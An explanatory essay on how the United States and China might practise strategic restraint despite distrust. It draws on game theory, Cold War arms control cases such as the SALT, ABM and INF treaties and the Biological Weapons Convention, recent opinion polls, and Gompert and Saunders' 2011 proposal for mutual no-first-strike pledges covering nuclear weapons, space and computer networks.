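# Strategic restraint between the United States and China without trust

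## What distrust and restraint mean between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are rivals, and each can do the other grave harm. Each can strike the other's cities with nuclear weapons, attack its satellites and computer networks, and withhold goods that its industry depends on. Their companies also build the most capable AI models in the world. Strategic restraint means choosing not to build, deploy or use such capabilities. A government that holds back risks falling behind a rival that does not, and Washington and Beijing each tend to expect the other not to hold back. Does their distrust rule out agreed restraint? And how much can they achieve without trust, relying only on each side's interest in avoiding harm to itself?

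The United States and China each have a strong interest in restraint. Strategists call it mutual vulnerability when neither side can prevent the other from doing it grave harm, and mutual deterrence when each side holds back because it fears retaliation. Deterrence doesn't require an agreement, only a belief that the other side can and would hit back. But it does far more to restrain the use of weapons than the building of them, and a government that fears a first strike may well build more. An agreement could therefore still help by limiting what each side builds, if the two governments can reach one.

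### Three kinds of distrust

Distrust here means expecting the other side to exploit one's restraint. A government can expect this for quite different reasons, and the common remark that there is "no trust" between Washington and Beijing obscures these differences.

Each government distrusts the other partly because of the other's aims. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust* (2012), Kenneth Lieberthal, then a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, and Wang Jisi, then dean of international studies at Peking University, defined "strategic distrust" as the perception that the other country will pursue its long-term goals at a concerted cost to one's own core interests. In one of their examples, the Obama administration assured Chinese leaders that it did not intend to contain China, but it also announced a "pivot" to Asia and decided to rotate marines through Darwin,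 Australia. Beijing gave more weight to the marines. The assurance could hardly have settled the question, because a government that did intend to contain China would have given the same one.

Distrust of compliance is the narrower expectation that the other side will break its promises. Chinese governments promised to protect intellectual property and buy more foreign products, but the problems persisted, and American officials assumed bad faith. Lieberthal and Wang think this was often a misreading, because the central authorities in Beijing could not carry out some of their own decisions across the country. But it is hard to tell from the outside whether a government is unwilling or unable to comply.

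A government can also distrust the other side's power to bind later leaders, even when it believes that the people across the table are sincere. Lieberthal and Wang warned in 2012 that American credibility in Beijing would suffer if a new Republican president dropped Obama's review of limits on technology exports. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) raised a similar worry in its report on China's external risks in 2026. It wrote that the unpredictability of American politics could severely test the Trump administration's "willingness and capacity" to honour the "Busan Consensus", CISS's name for what Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping settled in South Korea in October 2025. That phrase covers both whether the administration will choose to comply and what American politics will allow any president to keep.

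These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Inspectors can catch cheating, but they learn little about a government's aims and nothing about who will hold office in four years. The best protection against a change of leaders is probably a bargain that delivers its benefits quickly, or one that a successor would want to keep.

### Five forms of restraint

Restraint varies as much as distrust does. In an imagined case involving anti-satellite missile tests, the forms of restraint can be ranked by how much each gives the other side to rely on.

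| Form | What happens | What each government relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One country stops testing, whatever the other does | Its own judgement that tests cost more than they bring |
| Tacit | Each refrains while it sees the other refraining; nobody states a deal | Its view of the other's conduct |
| Declared | One or both announce that they will not test | The other's words, and the embarrassment of going back on them |
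| Agreed but unchecked | Both accept the same commitment, with no means of checking it | The other's interest in keeping the bargain |
| Verified | Both accept a commitment and check it, by their own means or by agreed inspection | What the checks can detect, and how soon |

The ranking reflects how firmly each commitment binds the two sides, not how long it will last. An unspoken understanding can outlast a signed agreement. Arms control is a broader term for cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It includes confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of a missile launch, which lower the risk of misreading the other side without removing any weapons.

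Evidence about one form of restraint does not settle questions about another, because each depends on different conditions. If talks on inspections collapse because one government will not open its sites, perhaps for fear of spies, tacit restraint may still continue. Similarly, ten years without a test by either country would not show that either would sign a ban, since a government that has promised nothing can test next year and may value that freedom. The absence of tests may not even be restraint, since a country with no use for a test gives up nothing by not holding one.

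Two governments can welcome the same declaration but interpret it differently, and later disagree over whether either has broken it. According to the Chinese government, President Biden assured Xi in Bali in 2022 that, among other things, the United States did not seek a new Cold War or want to revitalise alliances against China. The Diplomat's *Trans-Pacific View* (2023) lists the two sides' differing interpretations of such reassurances among the causes of the "trust deficit".

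### How deep the distrust runs

Lieberthal and Wang set out to describe the views of leaders and senior officials rather than the public. Each wrote the account of his own government's views, neither edited the other's, and they wrote the analysis together. By January 2012 Presidents Obama and Hu Jintao had met ten times, and the two governments held more than sixty formal dialogues a year, but this contact had not produced trust about long-term intentions.

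Lieberthal and Wang found that distrust was closer to accepted wisdom in Beijing than in Washington, where it was not the dominant view. Chinese distrust drew on memories of foreign domination and a conviction that America would try to hold back a rising power. Officials in Washington thought a constructive relationship was feasible but were unsure what a stronger China would do, and many in the US intelligence agencies believed that Chinese officials privately talked as if any gain for one country were a loss for the other. Lieberthal and Wang attributed the distrust to differences in political systems and values, the narrowing gap in power, and each side's poor understanding of how the other makes policy. That poor understanding may matter most for restraint, because each government took the other's actions to be more deliberate and better coordinated than they were. A state-owned company's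 investment or an American charity's project could therefore be mistaken for national strategy.

The study is fourteen years old, and it rests on the judgement of two well-placed scholars. Later signs do not suggest that distrust among leaders has faded. As The Diplomat noted, Xi left accusations of containment to the media and other officials for years before he himself accused Western countries of "all-round containment and suppression of China". On the American side, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former officials and China experts from 1 to 18 December 2025. In the resulting report, *Surveying the Experts*, none of them thought that China regarded the United States as a close partner, though this is only weak evidence of distrust.

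Most Americans view China unfavourably, but their views have been warming. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,507 adults from 23 to 29 March 2026, 71% had an unfavourable opinion of China and 27% a favourable one, compared with 83% and 14% in 2023 (Silver and Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*). In a larger Pew survey that January, of 8,512 adults, 28% called China an enemy and 60% a competitor. From 14 to 20 September, Pew asked 1,168 adults to rate China from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the average was 37, up from 28 in 2021 (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*). In the most recent poll, by YouGov from 20 to 23 November, 28% called China an enemy, 32% unfriendly, 17% friendly and 4% an ally (YouGov, 2026, *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*).

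The latest Chinese figures are older and harder to interpret. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* reports on a survey of 2,506 adults, run with Emory University between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Some 73% saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, up from 61% in a trial round of 1,428 people the previous summer, and the average rating was 34 out of 100. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) drew on 2,000 valid responses from July and September 2025. Favourability towards the United States had risen in a year from 1.85 to 2.38 out of 5, but 78.84% still agreed that American strategy was to contain China's development and rise. A similar share of Americans, 78%, said that China wants to play a dominant role in the world in a March 2026 poll, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for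 Both Nations*. Only 41% of Chinese respondents had agreed with that in 2025.

Those numbers show a great deal of distrust of the other government's aims. They do not measure whether people expect it to keep a particular promise, and the distrust does not amount to opposition to dealing with it. In the Carter Center's survey, 71% of Chinese respondents saw common interests with the United States in global security and 75% saw them in trade, though trade was also among the threats they named most often. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) found that more than half of Americans favour cooperation and engagement.

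The feelings also change with what people have just read. CISS gave some of its respondents news reports before asking them to rate the United States out of 100. People who read nothing gave an average of 40.67, compared with 35.27 for those who read negative reports, 48.05 for positive ones and 49.82 for neutral ones. An attitude that varies by nearly fifteen points depending on recent reading can't be a fixed barrier to agreement, or much of a foundation for one. The ratings also call for some caution because people in a one-party state may not answer such questions freely. In both countries, leaders rather than the public decide whether to hold back.

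### Whether trust has to come first

A widely repeated claim is that Washington and Beijing disagree about whether they need trust before they start cooperating. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, makes it most directly. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that Western traditions of security governance treat trust as something governments build gradually through rules, mechanisms and transparency, whereas China's diplomatic and security culture more often treats it as a precondition. Formal cooperation on a sensitive technology amid deep distrust can therefore look riskier to the Chinese side than no cooperation at all.

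Lieberthal and Wang had similarly written that Americans expect trust to grow out of joint work on practical problems such as North Korea's nuclear programme, while Chinese officials want the two sides to define their relationship first and work hard to get American agreement on the chosen phrase. If they are right, talks can go wrong when an American offers inspections as a way to create trust, a Chinese official asks for trust before inspections, and each concludes that the other is stalling.

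But Xiao does not push the claim very far. The same article calls "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and recommends limited cooperation on shared risks, which would not require such trust. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* goes further and proposes building trust in small steps through practical cooperation, roughly the sequence she had described as Western. Xiao (2026) still writes, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that progress in official talks will probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that it would help if neither side imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Asking for confidence first can therefore also be a way of asking for a concession.

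Yan Xuetong, another Tsinghua scholar, rejects the view that trust must come before cooperation. His *China-US Cooperation without Mutual Trust* (2014) argues that trust results from long-term strategic cooperation, and that an incentive makes cooperation possible by making it safe and productive. Yan notes that Obama and Hu both called for mutual trust as the basis of long-term cooperation, so the tendency to put trust first is not uniquely Chinese. *The Need For Strategic Reassurance in the 21st Century*, from the Washington-based Arms Control Association, shows the same tendency, arguing that wary states may have to show that their long-term intentions are benign before they can solve problems together.

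Yan's historical cases support his argument less than he wants. Churchill worked with Stalin against Hitler, Mao with Nixon while both faced the Soviet Union, and Jiang Zemin with George W. Bush against terrorists a few months after a Chinese and an American aircraft had collided over the South China Sea. In each case the partners had a common enemy, and neither had to give up much that it could have used against the other. Only his remaining case, the nuclear reductions that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to, involves restraint between rivals, and that treaty provided for inspectors to check compliance.

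*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because policy-makers misjudge the opponent's motives. At the panel where Yan spoke, the American analyst Bonnie Glaser took a middle position. According to the Asan Institute's *US-China Strategic (Dis)trust*, she considered some mistrust fairly harmless but thought it could do serious damage when governments interpret each other's long-term strategies. Her view seems the most defensible. The evidence for a cultural divide over trust consists mainly of observations by a handful of scholars, who disagree among themselves.

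Actual attempts at restraint are a better guide, and four questions matter for each. What harm did each side fear? Often one side feared the weapon while the other feared inspections. What did they agree to, if anything, and in which of the five forms? What gave each side a reason to comply: the threat of retaliation, a worse alternative, reputation, or a benefit it would lose if the other side walked away? And did the restraint hold, meaning that a government refrained from something it could do and would otherwise have done?

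## How rivals can agree without trust, and where distrust stops them

The idea of arms control as cooperation between potential enemies comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, and most scholars still use their 1961 definition. The political scientist Jane Vaynman points out in *Enemies in Agreement* that this definition classifies agreements by their purpose rather than their contents, so a measure against accidental war counts as arms control just as much as a cap on missiles.

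Schelling explained in *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, why enemies would cooperate at all. In military preparations, and even in war, one side's loss need not be the other's gain. Two governments with incompatible aims can both lose from an arms race or an accidental war, so both can gain by avoiding it. Schelling treated arms control as an extension of military strategy and doubted that it always means fewer weapons. A country that replaces bombers on open airfields with missiles in submarines may keep just as many warheads, but its rival has less to gain by striking first.

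A shared interest in avoiding harm doesn't produce restraint by itself, because each government might do better if only the other held back than if both did.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that every year two governments each decide whether to build some weapon or hold back. The table gives illustrative scores, or payoffs, for one of them.

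| | The other holds back | The other builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | R = 3 | S = −4 |
| It builds | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the two sides play only once, both build, because each does better by building whatever the other does. A side that builds gets 5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than −4 if the other builds. Each ends up with 1, although each would have had 3 if both had held back.

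Repetition changes this, because a government that cheats today can pay for it later. Suppose each side holds back until it catches the other building, and then builds ever after. Two more numbers now matter. The discount factor d measures how much a government cares about the next round compared with this one, so at d = 0.9 a gain next year is worth nine-tenths of the same gain today. The lag L is the number of rounds that a cheat enjoys before the other side finds out and responds. A cheat scores T for L rounds and P from then on, while a government that holds back scores R every time. Holding back pays if

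d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 is about 0.48, restraint survives a lag of six rounds but not seven. Over all future rounds, holding back is worth 30, slightly more than cheating with a lag of six rounds (28.7) and slightly less than cheating with a lag of seven (30.9).

If unrestrained rivalry hurts more, so that P drops from 1 to −3, the right-hand side falls to 2/8 and restraint survives a lag of thirteen rounds. The governments are no more honest or patient than before, but cheating now leads to a worse outcome, so restraint can hold even if each takes longer to catch the other. This is the strongest reason to think that two countries able to do each other grave harm might hold back without trust.

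The lag between a breach and the response includes more than detection, because a government also has to believe its own evidence, decide what to do and then do it. Some breaches are obvious at once, such as one warship cutting across another's bow. This is partly why the Soviet-American Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 could work without inspectors. Other breaches may leave little time to respond, a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies for a pause in AI development.

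The model assumes that there is no known final round, since otherwise each side would cheat in it, and then in the round before. It also assumes that cheating is always detected after L rounds, that there are no false alarms, and that the injured side responds by building again. Finally, it assumes that no breach is decisive, because a country that won outright before it was detected would not have to fear punishment.

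The model also assumes that both sides see the same payoffs, which may be its least realistic assumption. Suppose the lag is ten rounds and Washington believes that rivalry hurts both countries badly (P = −3). It will expect an agreement to hold. But if Beijing thinks it is doing fairly well from the rivalry (P = 1), it will cheat, and Washington won't understand why.

The formula leaves out S, the score for a government that holds back while the other builds, because the formula shows only whether a government would want to cheat. S matters once a government suspects that its rival will cheat from the first round whatever the consequences. With the scores in the table, a government that signs an agreement with an honest rival gains 2 points a round, or 20 in all. If the rival cheats, the government loses 5 points a round until it responds. A government that can respond after one round should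 therefore sign if it thinks the rival is at least 20% likely to be honest. If it needs six rounds to respond, that threshold rises to 54%. Fast detection greatly reduces the trust needed to sign, though some is still necessary.

### When both sides would rather hold back

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government wants to cheat. Distrust can also ruin restraint between governments that don't want to cheat. Game theorists illustrate this with the stag hunt, Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter can leave and catch a hare alone.

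Let the payoffs be R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Mutual restraint is now the best outcome for both governments, and one that is sure of the other will hold back. But if it expects the other to build, it does better by building too, since it then gets 1 instead of 0. If the other holds back with probability p, holding back scores 4p on average and building scores 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is at least as good only if p is 50% or more. Two governments that each put the chance at 40% will both build, and each will probably take the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

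A more harmful rivalry again makes restraint easier. If P falls to 0.25, a 20% chance that the other will hold back is enough. But if P stays at 1 and S falls from 0 to −4, making it much worse to hold back alone, the required probability rises to 83%. Nuclear weapons can create both the fear of a ruinous arms race, which favours restraint, and the fear of a surprise attack on a country that has disarmed, which works against it.

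An outsider can't easily tell which game two governments are playing, because a distrustful government builds weapons in both. But the two games need different remedies. A government tempted to cheat must expect detection and retaliation, while one that arms out of fear needs reassurance.

Promises alone can't reassure a rival, because an untrustworthy government could make the same promises. Obama's assurances about containment settled little in Beijing for this reason. Costly signals are actions that an untrustworthy government would find too expensive or too risky to copy. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found that these signals can reassure a rival if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

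A convincing gesture has to demand a bigger sacrifice from a government that plans to cheat than from an honest one, such as giving up the forces that an attack would require. Otherwise the cheat might make it too, because it has more to gain. A government with the stag-hunt payoffs gains 3 points if it persuades its rival to hold back, because its score goes from 1 to 4. A government with the earlier payoffs that plans to cheat as soon as the rival relaxes gains 4 in the first round, so it would sacrifice more to make the same gesture. Kydd applied his theory to the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have depended on such forces.

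Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support. The result is encouraging, but experimenters can set the payoffs and tell the players what they are, which nobody can do for Washington and Beijing. Signals can help two trustworthy governments recognise each other, but they can't make an untrustworthy government safe to deal with. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd (2007) argues that most of the mistrust at the start of the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy, and he does not think reassurance would have ended the conflict early.

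### Why inspection can be dangerous

Governments could catch cheating almost immediately if they let each other's inspectors go anywhere at any time. It would then hardly matter whether a rival was honest or what it ultimately wanted. Yet arms control remains unusual. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is rare because an inspector who sees enough to prove that a country has kept its word may also see enough to help attack it. An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles can also learn where the guards stand, which buildings matter and how well the other weapons work.

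In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, one country could arm and another monitors it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, and the new weapon then becomes known because its owner wants to bargain with it. If the attempt fails, the monitor still detects it with probability τ. The chance that the attempt comes to light is λ + τ(1 − λ), or 55% if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. To deter cheating, that chance multiplied by the benefits the cheat would forfeit must outweigh the temptation to arm. This sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum rises if the country could arm quickly or if success would greatly shift the balance of power.

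The security requirement also sets a maximum level of monitoring. As monitoring becomes more intrusive, the monitoring country's prospects in a war or an arms race improve, and eventually it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal can work only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Sometimes satellites and spies meet the minimum by themselves, so neither side has to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a breach would leave the other side no worse off militarily than if there had been no deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming until then.

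Iraq is their most dramatic case. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, but he went on obstructing inspectors. He most fiercely protected his palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded his life. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because the United States was trying to organise his overthrow and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

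Between the world wars, the great powers agreed in Washington and London to limit large warships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The British Admiralty thought inspections were clearly unnecessary for counting ships. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and former conscripts could be called back up. Britain refused inspection, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and inspectors would have revealed what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval limits slowed spending on large warships for over a decade, but other kinds of arming continued.

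Better-designed inspections can sometimes verify an agreement without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which could evade satellites because they travelled on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors access to sensitive American factories. The negotiators then settled on narrower inspections, with continuous monitoring of only one missile plant on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than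 to protect Soviet military power. The two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and Iraq is an extreme one, since few governments negotiate with a country that is trying to overthrow them. Still, their argument explains why a government with nothing to hide about the banned weapon might turn inspectors away. It also suggests that the burden of inspections will seldom be equal. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to threaten a country more if its government controls the press and its armed forces own the inspected sites and help keep the regime in power. That description fits China much better than the United States. American officials may therefore think it fair to offer identical inspections to both sides, while Chinese officials see a much larger sacrifice for China.

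### The Soviet-American record

The two superpowers began limiting nuclear weapons because both could see where unrestrained competition would lead. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, the process started with a secret letter from President Lyndon Johnson to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 21 January 1967. Johnson wrote that he was under pressure to build missile defences and more weapons to get through Soviet defences. If he gave in, Kosygin would feel compelled to follow, and both countries would spend colossal sums without becoming much safer. Johnson was in effect describing a prisoner's dilemma and telling Kosygin that both countries would do badly if neither held back.

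The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to two agreements in 1972. SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and then shield itself from retaliation. Neither agreement provided for inspections. An American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile and bomber forces had failed, and Coe and Vaynman argue that agreement became possible because each side could now check the other by satellite. The negotiators chose to limit things that satellites could see, so they counted silos and submarine tubes rather than the missiles inside them.

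For thirty years neither country built a nationwide missile defence, and Johnson's letter suggests that the United States might otherwise have done so. SALT I restrained them less because it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added more. As with the naval treaties, the two sides held back roughly where each could check the other, and competed elsewhere.

The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites had not deterred the breach, but they exposed it in 1983, before it could do much harm. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and corrected it. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, whereas the players in the game would have gone straight back to unrestrained rivalry.

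The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 fared much worse. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and analysts can't distinguish a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory in satellite images. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. American suspicions grew after anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and a defector described the programme in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it only in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect. If each round of the game lasts a year, seventeen years is longer than restraint survives in either version.

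Inspection is only part of the difference, because Soviet leaders also had little reason to fear retaliation in kind, even if they were caught. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States showed little sign of wanting them back. We can't tell from this case whether the lack of quick detection or the lack of a credible punishment mattered more. Inspections would also have been hard to arrange. In the 1990s, when the Soviet programme was no longer a secret, the United States still resisted routine inspections, mainly to protect its own work on biological defence.

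### Binding the next government

The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew under George W. Bush after giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed. Russia was complying at the time, but American officials wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea, which had hardly been a concern when the treaty was signed in 1972. In 2018 Donald Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran, which was also complying. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them.

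Inspections cannot protect an agreement from a later leader who faces different dangers or weighs the same ones differently. Van der Horst and Niu note in *Navigating Multipolarity* that classical arms control theory explains why the superpowers signed the ABM and INF treaties but is poorly suited to explaining why the United States later left them.

To see how much such doubts matter in the repeated game, suppose there is a 10% chance each year, or about one in three over a four-year presidential term, that a new leader on either side will end the agreement and return both countries to open rivalry. This makes the future benefits of restraint less certain, which has the same effect as lowering d from 0.9 to 0.81. Restraint then survives a lag of only three rounds instead of six, or six instead of thirteen if rivalry is more harmful. A government that expects the other side's next leader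 to walk away therefore has more reason to cheat in the meantime.

Unlike cheating, withdrawal is open, so a long notice period can protect a government from surprise even though it can't keep its partner in the agreement. Russia had six months to prepare for the American departure, and the day after it happened, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

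### Whether arms control works only when nobody needs it

Some strategists think arms control between rivals is misguided. Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards* (1992), often said that arms control works best when it is needed least. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies this idea to China and Russia. He argues that the United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but doesn't need them, while the adversaries it does need agreements with want to overturn the international order that Washington wants to preserve. He thinks this makes meaningful arms control impossible, though he doesn't object to talks. He quotes Ronald Reagan's remark that countries are armed because they mistrust each other, rather than the other way round.

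Trachtenberg disputes the game's payoffs. If Chinese leaders prefer open competition to mutual restraint, because they expect to win it or because their larger aims require the weapons, then P is greater than R for them. In that case faster detection can't help, since even a perfectly verified agreement would give them less than they expect without one.

He also writes that American officials believed the ABM Treaty would discourage the Soviet Union from building large offensive forces, but that its greatest build-up of large weapons for attacking American forces came afterwards. Moscow later broke the INF Treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Trachtenberg is vice-president, adds that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the process. This objection is harder to answer, because the United States publicly accused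 Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and left it only in 2019. Satellites can help a government notice a breach sooner, but they don't make politicians decide any faster whether to respond.

Adversaries can nevertheless reach some agreements worth having. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty while American forces were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam, and Reagan signed the INF Treaty less than five years after he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Wolfsthal (2020) contends in *Why Arms Control?* that verified agreements arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. That claim is modest and hard to prove, since nobody knows what the two countries would have built otherwise. But whether an agreement kept the arms race from getting worse is a better standard than Trachtenberg's, which seems to count an agreement as a failure if the rivalry continues.

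The two sides also don't need to want the same thing from an agreement. Trachtenberg complains that the Soviet Union used arms control to slow American progress in technologies where the Soviets were behind. The United States also looked for gains. The historian John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons for negotiating, and shows that the Nixon administration combined them in its approach to the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman argue that even a government that wants military superiority should prefer to have it as cheaply as possible, and that an agreement reflecting its superiority would save it money.

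Vaynman replies to the sceptics that uncertainty about a rival can make agreement possible. A government that is certain its rival will cheat won't sign anything. If political change in the rival country makes the government less certain, a closely monitored agreement becomes worth the risk, even if it still half expects to find cheating. She thinks this happened in 1987, when American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and Soviet officials were studying Reagan's political troubles at home. The earlier figures illustrate how this could work. A government that thinks its rival is 10% likely to be honest should refuse an agreement with either a one-round or a six-round lag. At 50%, it should accept the one-round lag but still refuse the six-round lag.

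Gray was right that agreements come more easily when relations improve, and the INF Treaty would have been hard to imagine without Gorbachev. Perkovich replies that restraint can also improve relations. Still, the Cold War may make agreement between Washington and Beijing look more likely than it is. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the international system. Both feared that such challenges could lead to war. The United States and China have no comparable position to protect together, since many in Washington see China as the main challenger to American dominance.

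Much therefore depends on what China wants from its weapons. Trachtenberg sees its nuclear build-up as part of an effort to displace the United States, while Perkovich thinks one purpose is to make sure enough missiles would survive an American first strike. If Trachtenberg is right, no inspection system will persuade Beijing to limit its nuclear forces, but if Perkovich is right, Chinese leaders might accept limits in return for something that made those forces less vulnerable to attack. China's willingness to agree may also vary from one danger to another, because a government that wants more missiles can still want to avoid collisions at sea.

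## The 2011 proposal for mutual restraint, and its test in space

In 2011 two American strategists, David Gompert and Phillip Saunders, suggested in *The Paradox of Power* that the United States and China bargain over several kinds of weapon at once. Each would promise not to strike first with nuclear weapons and not to be the first to attack satellites or vital computer networks. A government that rejects limits on one weapon may accept them on another. Gompert had been Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence, and Saunders directed a centre on the Chinese military at the National Defense University in Washington. The paradox in their title is that a country becomes more exposed as it becomes more powerful, because its economy and armed forces come to depend on satellites and networks that an enemy can attack.

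In *Sino-American Strategic Restraint in an Age of Vulnerability*, a January 2012 summary of their book, Gompert and Saunders wrote that an interest in avoiding harm could move Washington and Beijing towards restraint "even with distrust".

### From vulnerability to restraint

Gompert and Saunders began by arguing that a large and capable attacker could add to its forces more cheaply than a defender could protect itself, whether the weapons were nuclear missiles, anti-satellite weapons or malicious software. They compared the SM-3, an American interceptor, with the Minuteman III, an intercontinental nuclear missile. Each interceptor cost about $3 million more than each missile. If a missile carries three warheads and the defender needs two interceptors for each warhead, the defender must buy six interceptors to counter one missile. The comparison is rough because the SM-3 was designed to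 stop shorter-range missiles.

Satellites are fragile, follow predictable orbits and cannot be hidden. Gompert and Saunders assumed that an average satellite cost $100 million to build and $50 million to launch, and estimated that the same $150 million would buy nearly four interceptors. For computer networks, they noted that advanced defensive software had 5 to 10 million lines of code while malicious programs averaged 170, though lines of code are a poor measure of effort.

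The figures for space are the most outdated. Companies now launch small satellites by the thousand, and an interceptor may cost more than the satellite it destroys, so missiles are a poor way to disable a large constellation. Jamming and software attacks remain a threat because they can affect many satellites at once.

If neither country can afford to defend itself, both are vulnerable. The vulnerability of the United States was easier to see, since by the book's count it had 201 working satellites to China's 47. But China was catching up relative to the size of its economy, launching about one satellite a year for every $712 billion of national output, compared with one for every $831 billion in the United States.

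Each country could also hit back, so an attacker stood to lose more than it gained. Gompert and Saunders concluded that the conditions for mutual deterrence already existed for nuclear weapons and in space, and were forming in cyberspace. They did not think deterrence was enough, partly because an attack on satellites or networks kills few people directly, so leaders might order one more readily than a nuclear strike. It is also hard to tell when such a war has begun. Unlike a nuclear war, which starts with an explosion, a war in space could start with jamming and escalate gradually to the destruction of satellites.

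They therefore wanted the two governments to build agreed restraint on top of deterrence. The book arranges the whole scheme as a ladder, shown here from the bottom up.

| Level | What it consists of |
| --- | --- |
| Mutual vulnerability | Neither country can reasonably expect to stop an attack |
| Mutual deterrence | Each can retaliate, so each has a reason to hold back even without an agreement |
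| Mutual restraint | Each promises not to strike first in any of the three fields, and political leaders control military cyber operations |
| Confidence-building measures | Openness about nuclear forces and doctrine, notice of launches, and consultation about suspicious network activity and threats from third parties |
| Dialogue | Regular high-level talks about all of this |

The lowest two levels describe the countries' situation, while the upper three depend on what their governments choose. The levels are not in chronological order, since talks would have to start before the governments could exchange promises.

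The promises differ in scope. The nuclear one is a mutual pledge of no first use, which China already makes to everyone and the United States does not. In space, each country would agree not to be the first to interfere with the other's access, in peace or war. That would rule out jamming a satellite's signals as well as blowing it up. The pledge on networks covers only those vital to the other country's well-being, such as the ones that run its financial system. *The Future of Sino-American Relations*, a short version by the same two writers in The National Interest, explains that the network pledge would allow espionage, and also attacks on military networks during a war, provided that political leaders kept tight control of the attacks.

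All three pledges would protect allies too. If China attacked Japan's satellites, for example, the United States could retaliate in kind without breaking its pledge. Gompert and Saunders insisted on a package because China wanted the nuclear pledge, while the United States, which relied more on satellites, had more to gain from the one on space. They considered the American nuclear concession token, since Washington could not stop China from building forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate.

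### Why they gave up on disarmament

Gompert and Saunders proposed limits on the use of weapons because they judged limits on the weapons themselves largely impractical and unverifiable. For nuclear weapons, the difference in numbers was a bigger obstacle than verification. China had about fifty intercontinental missiles and was reluctant to join talks until the United States and Russia cut their arsenals towards its level.

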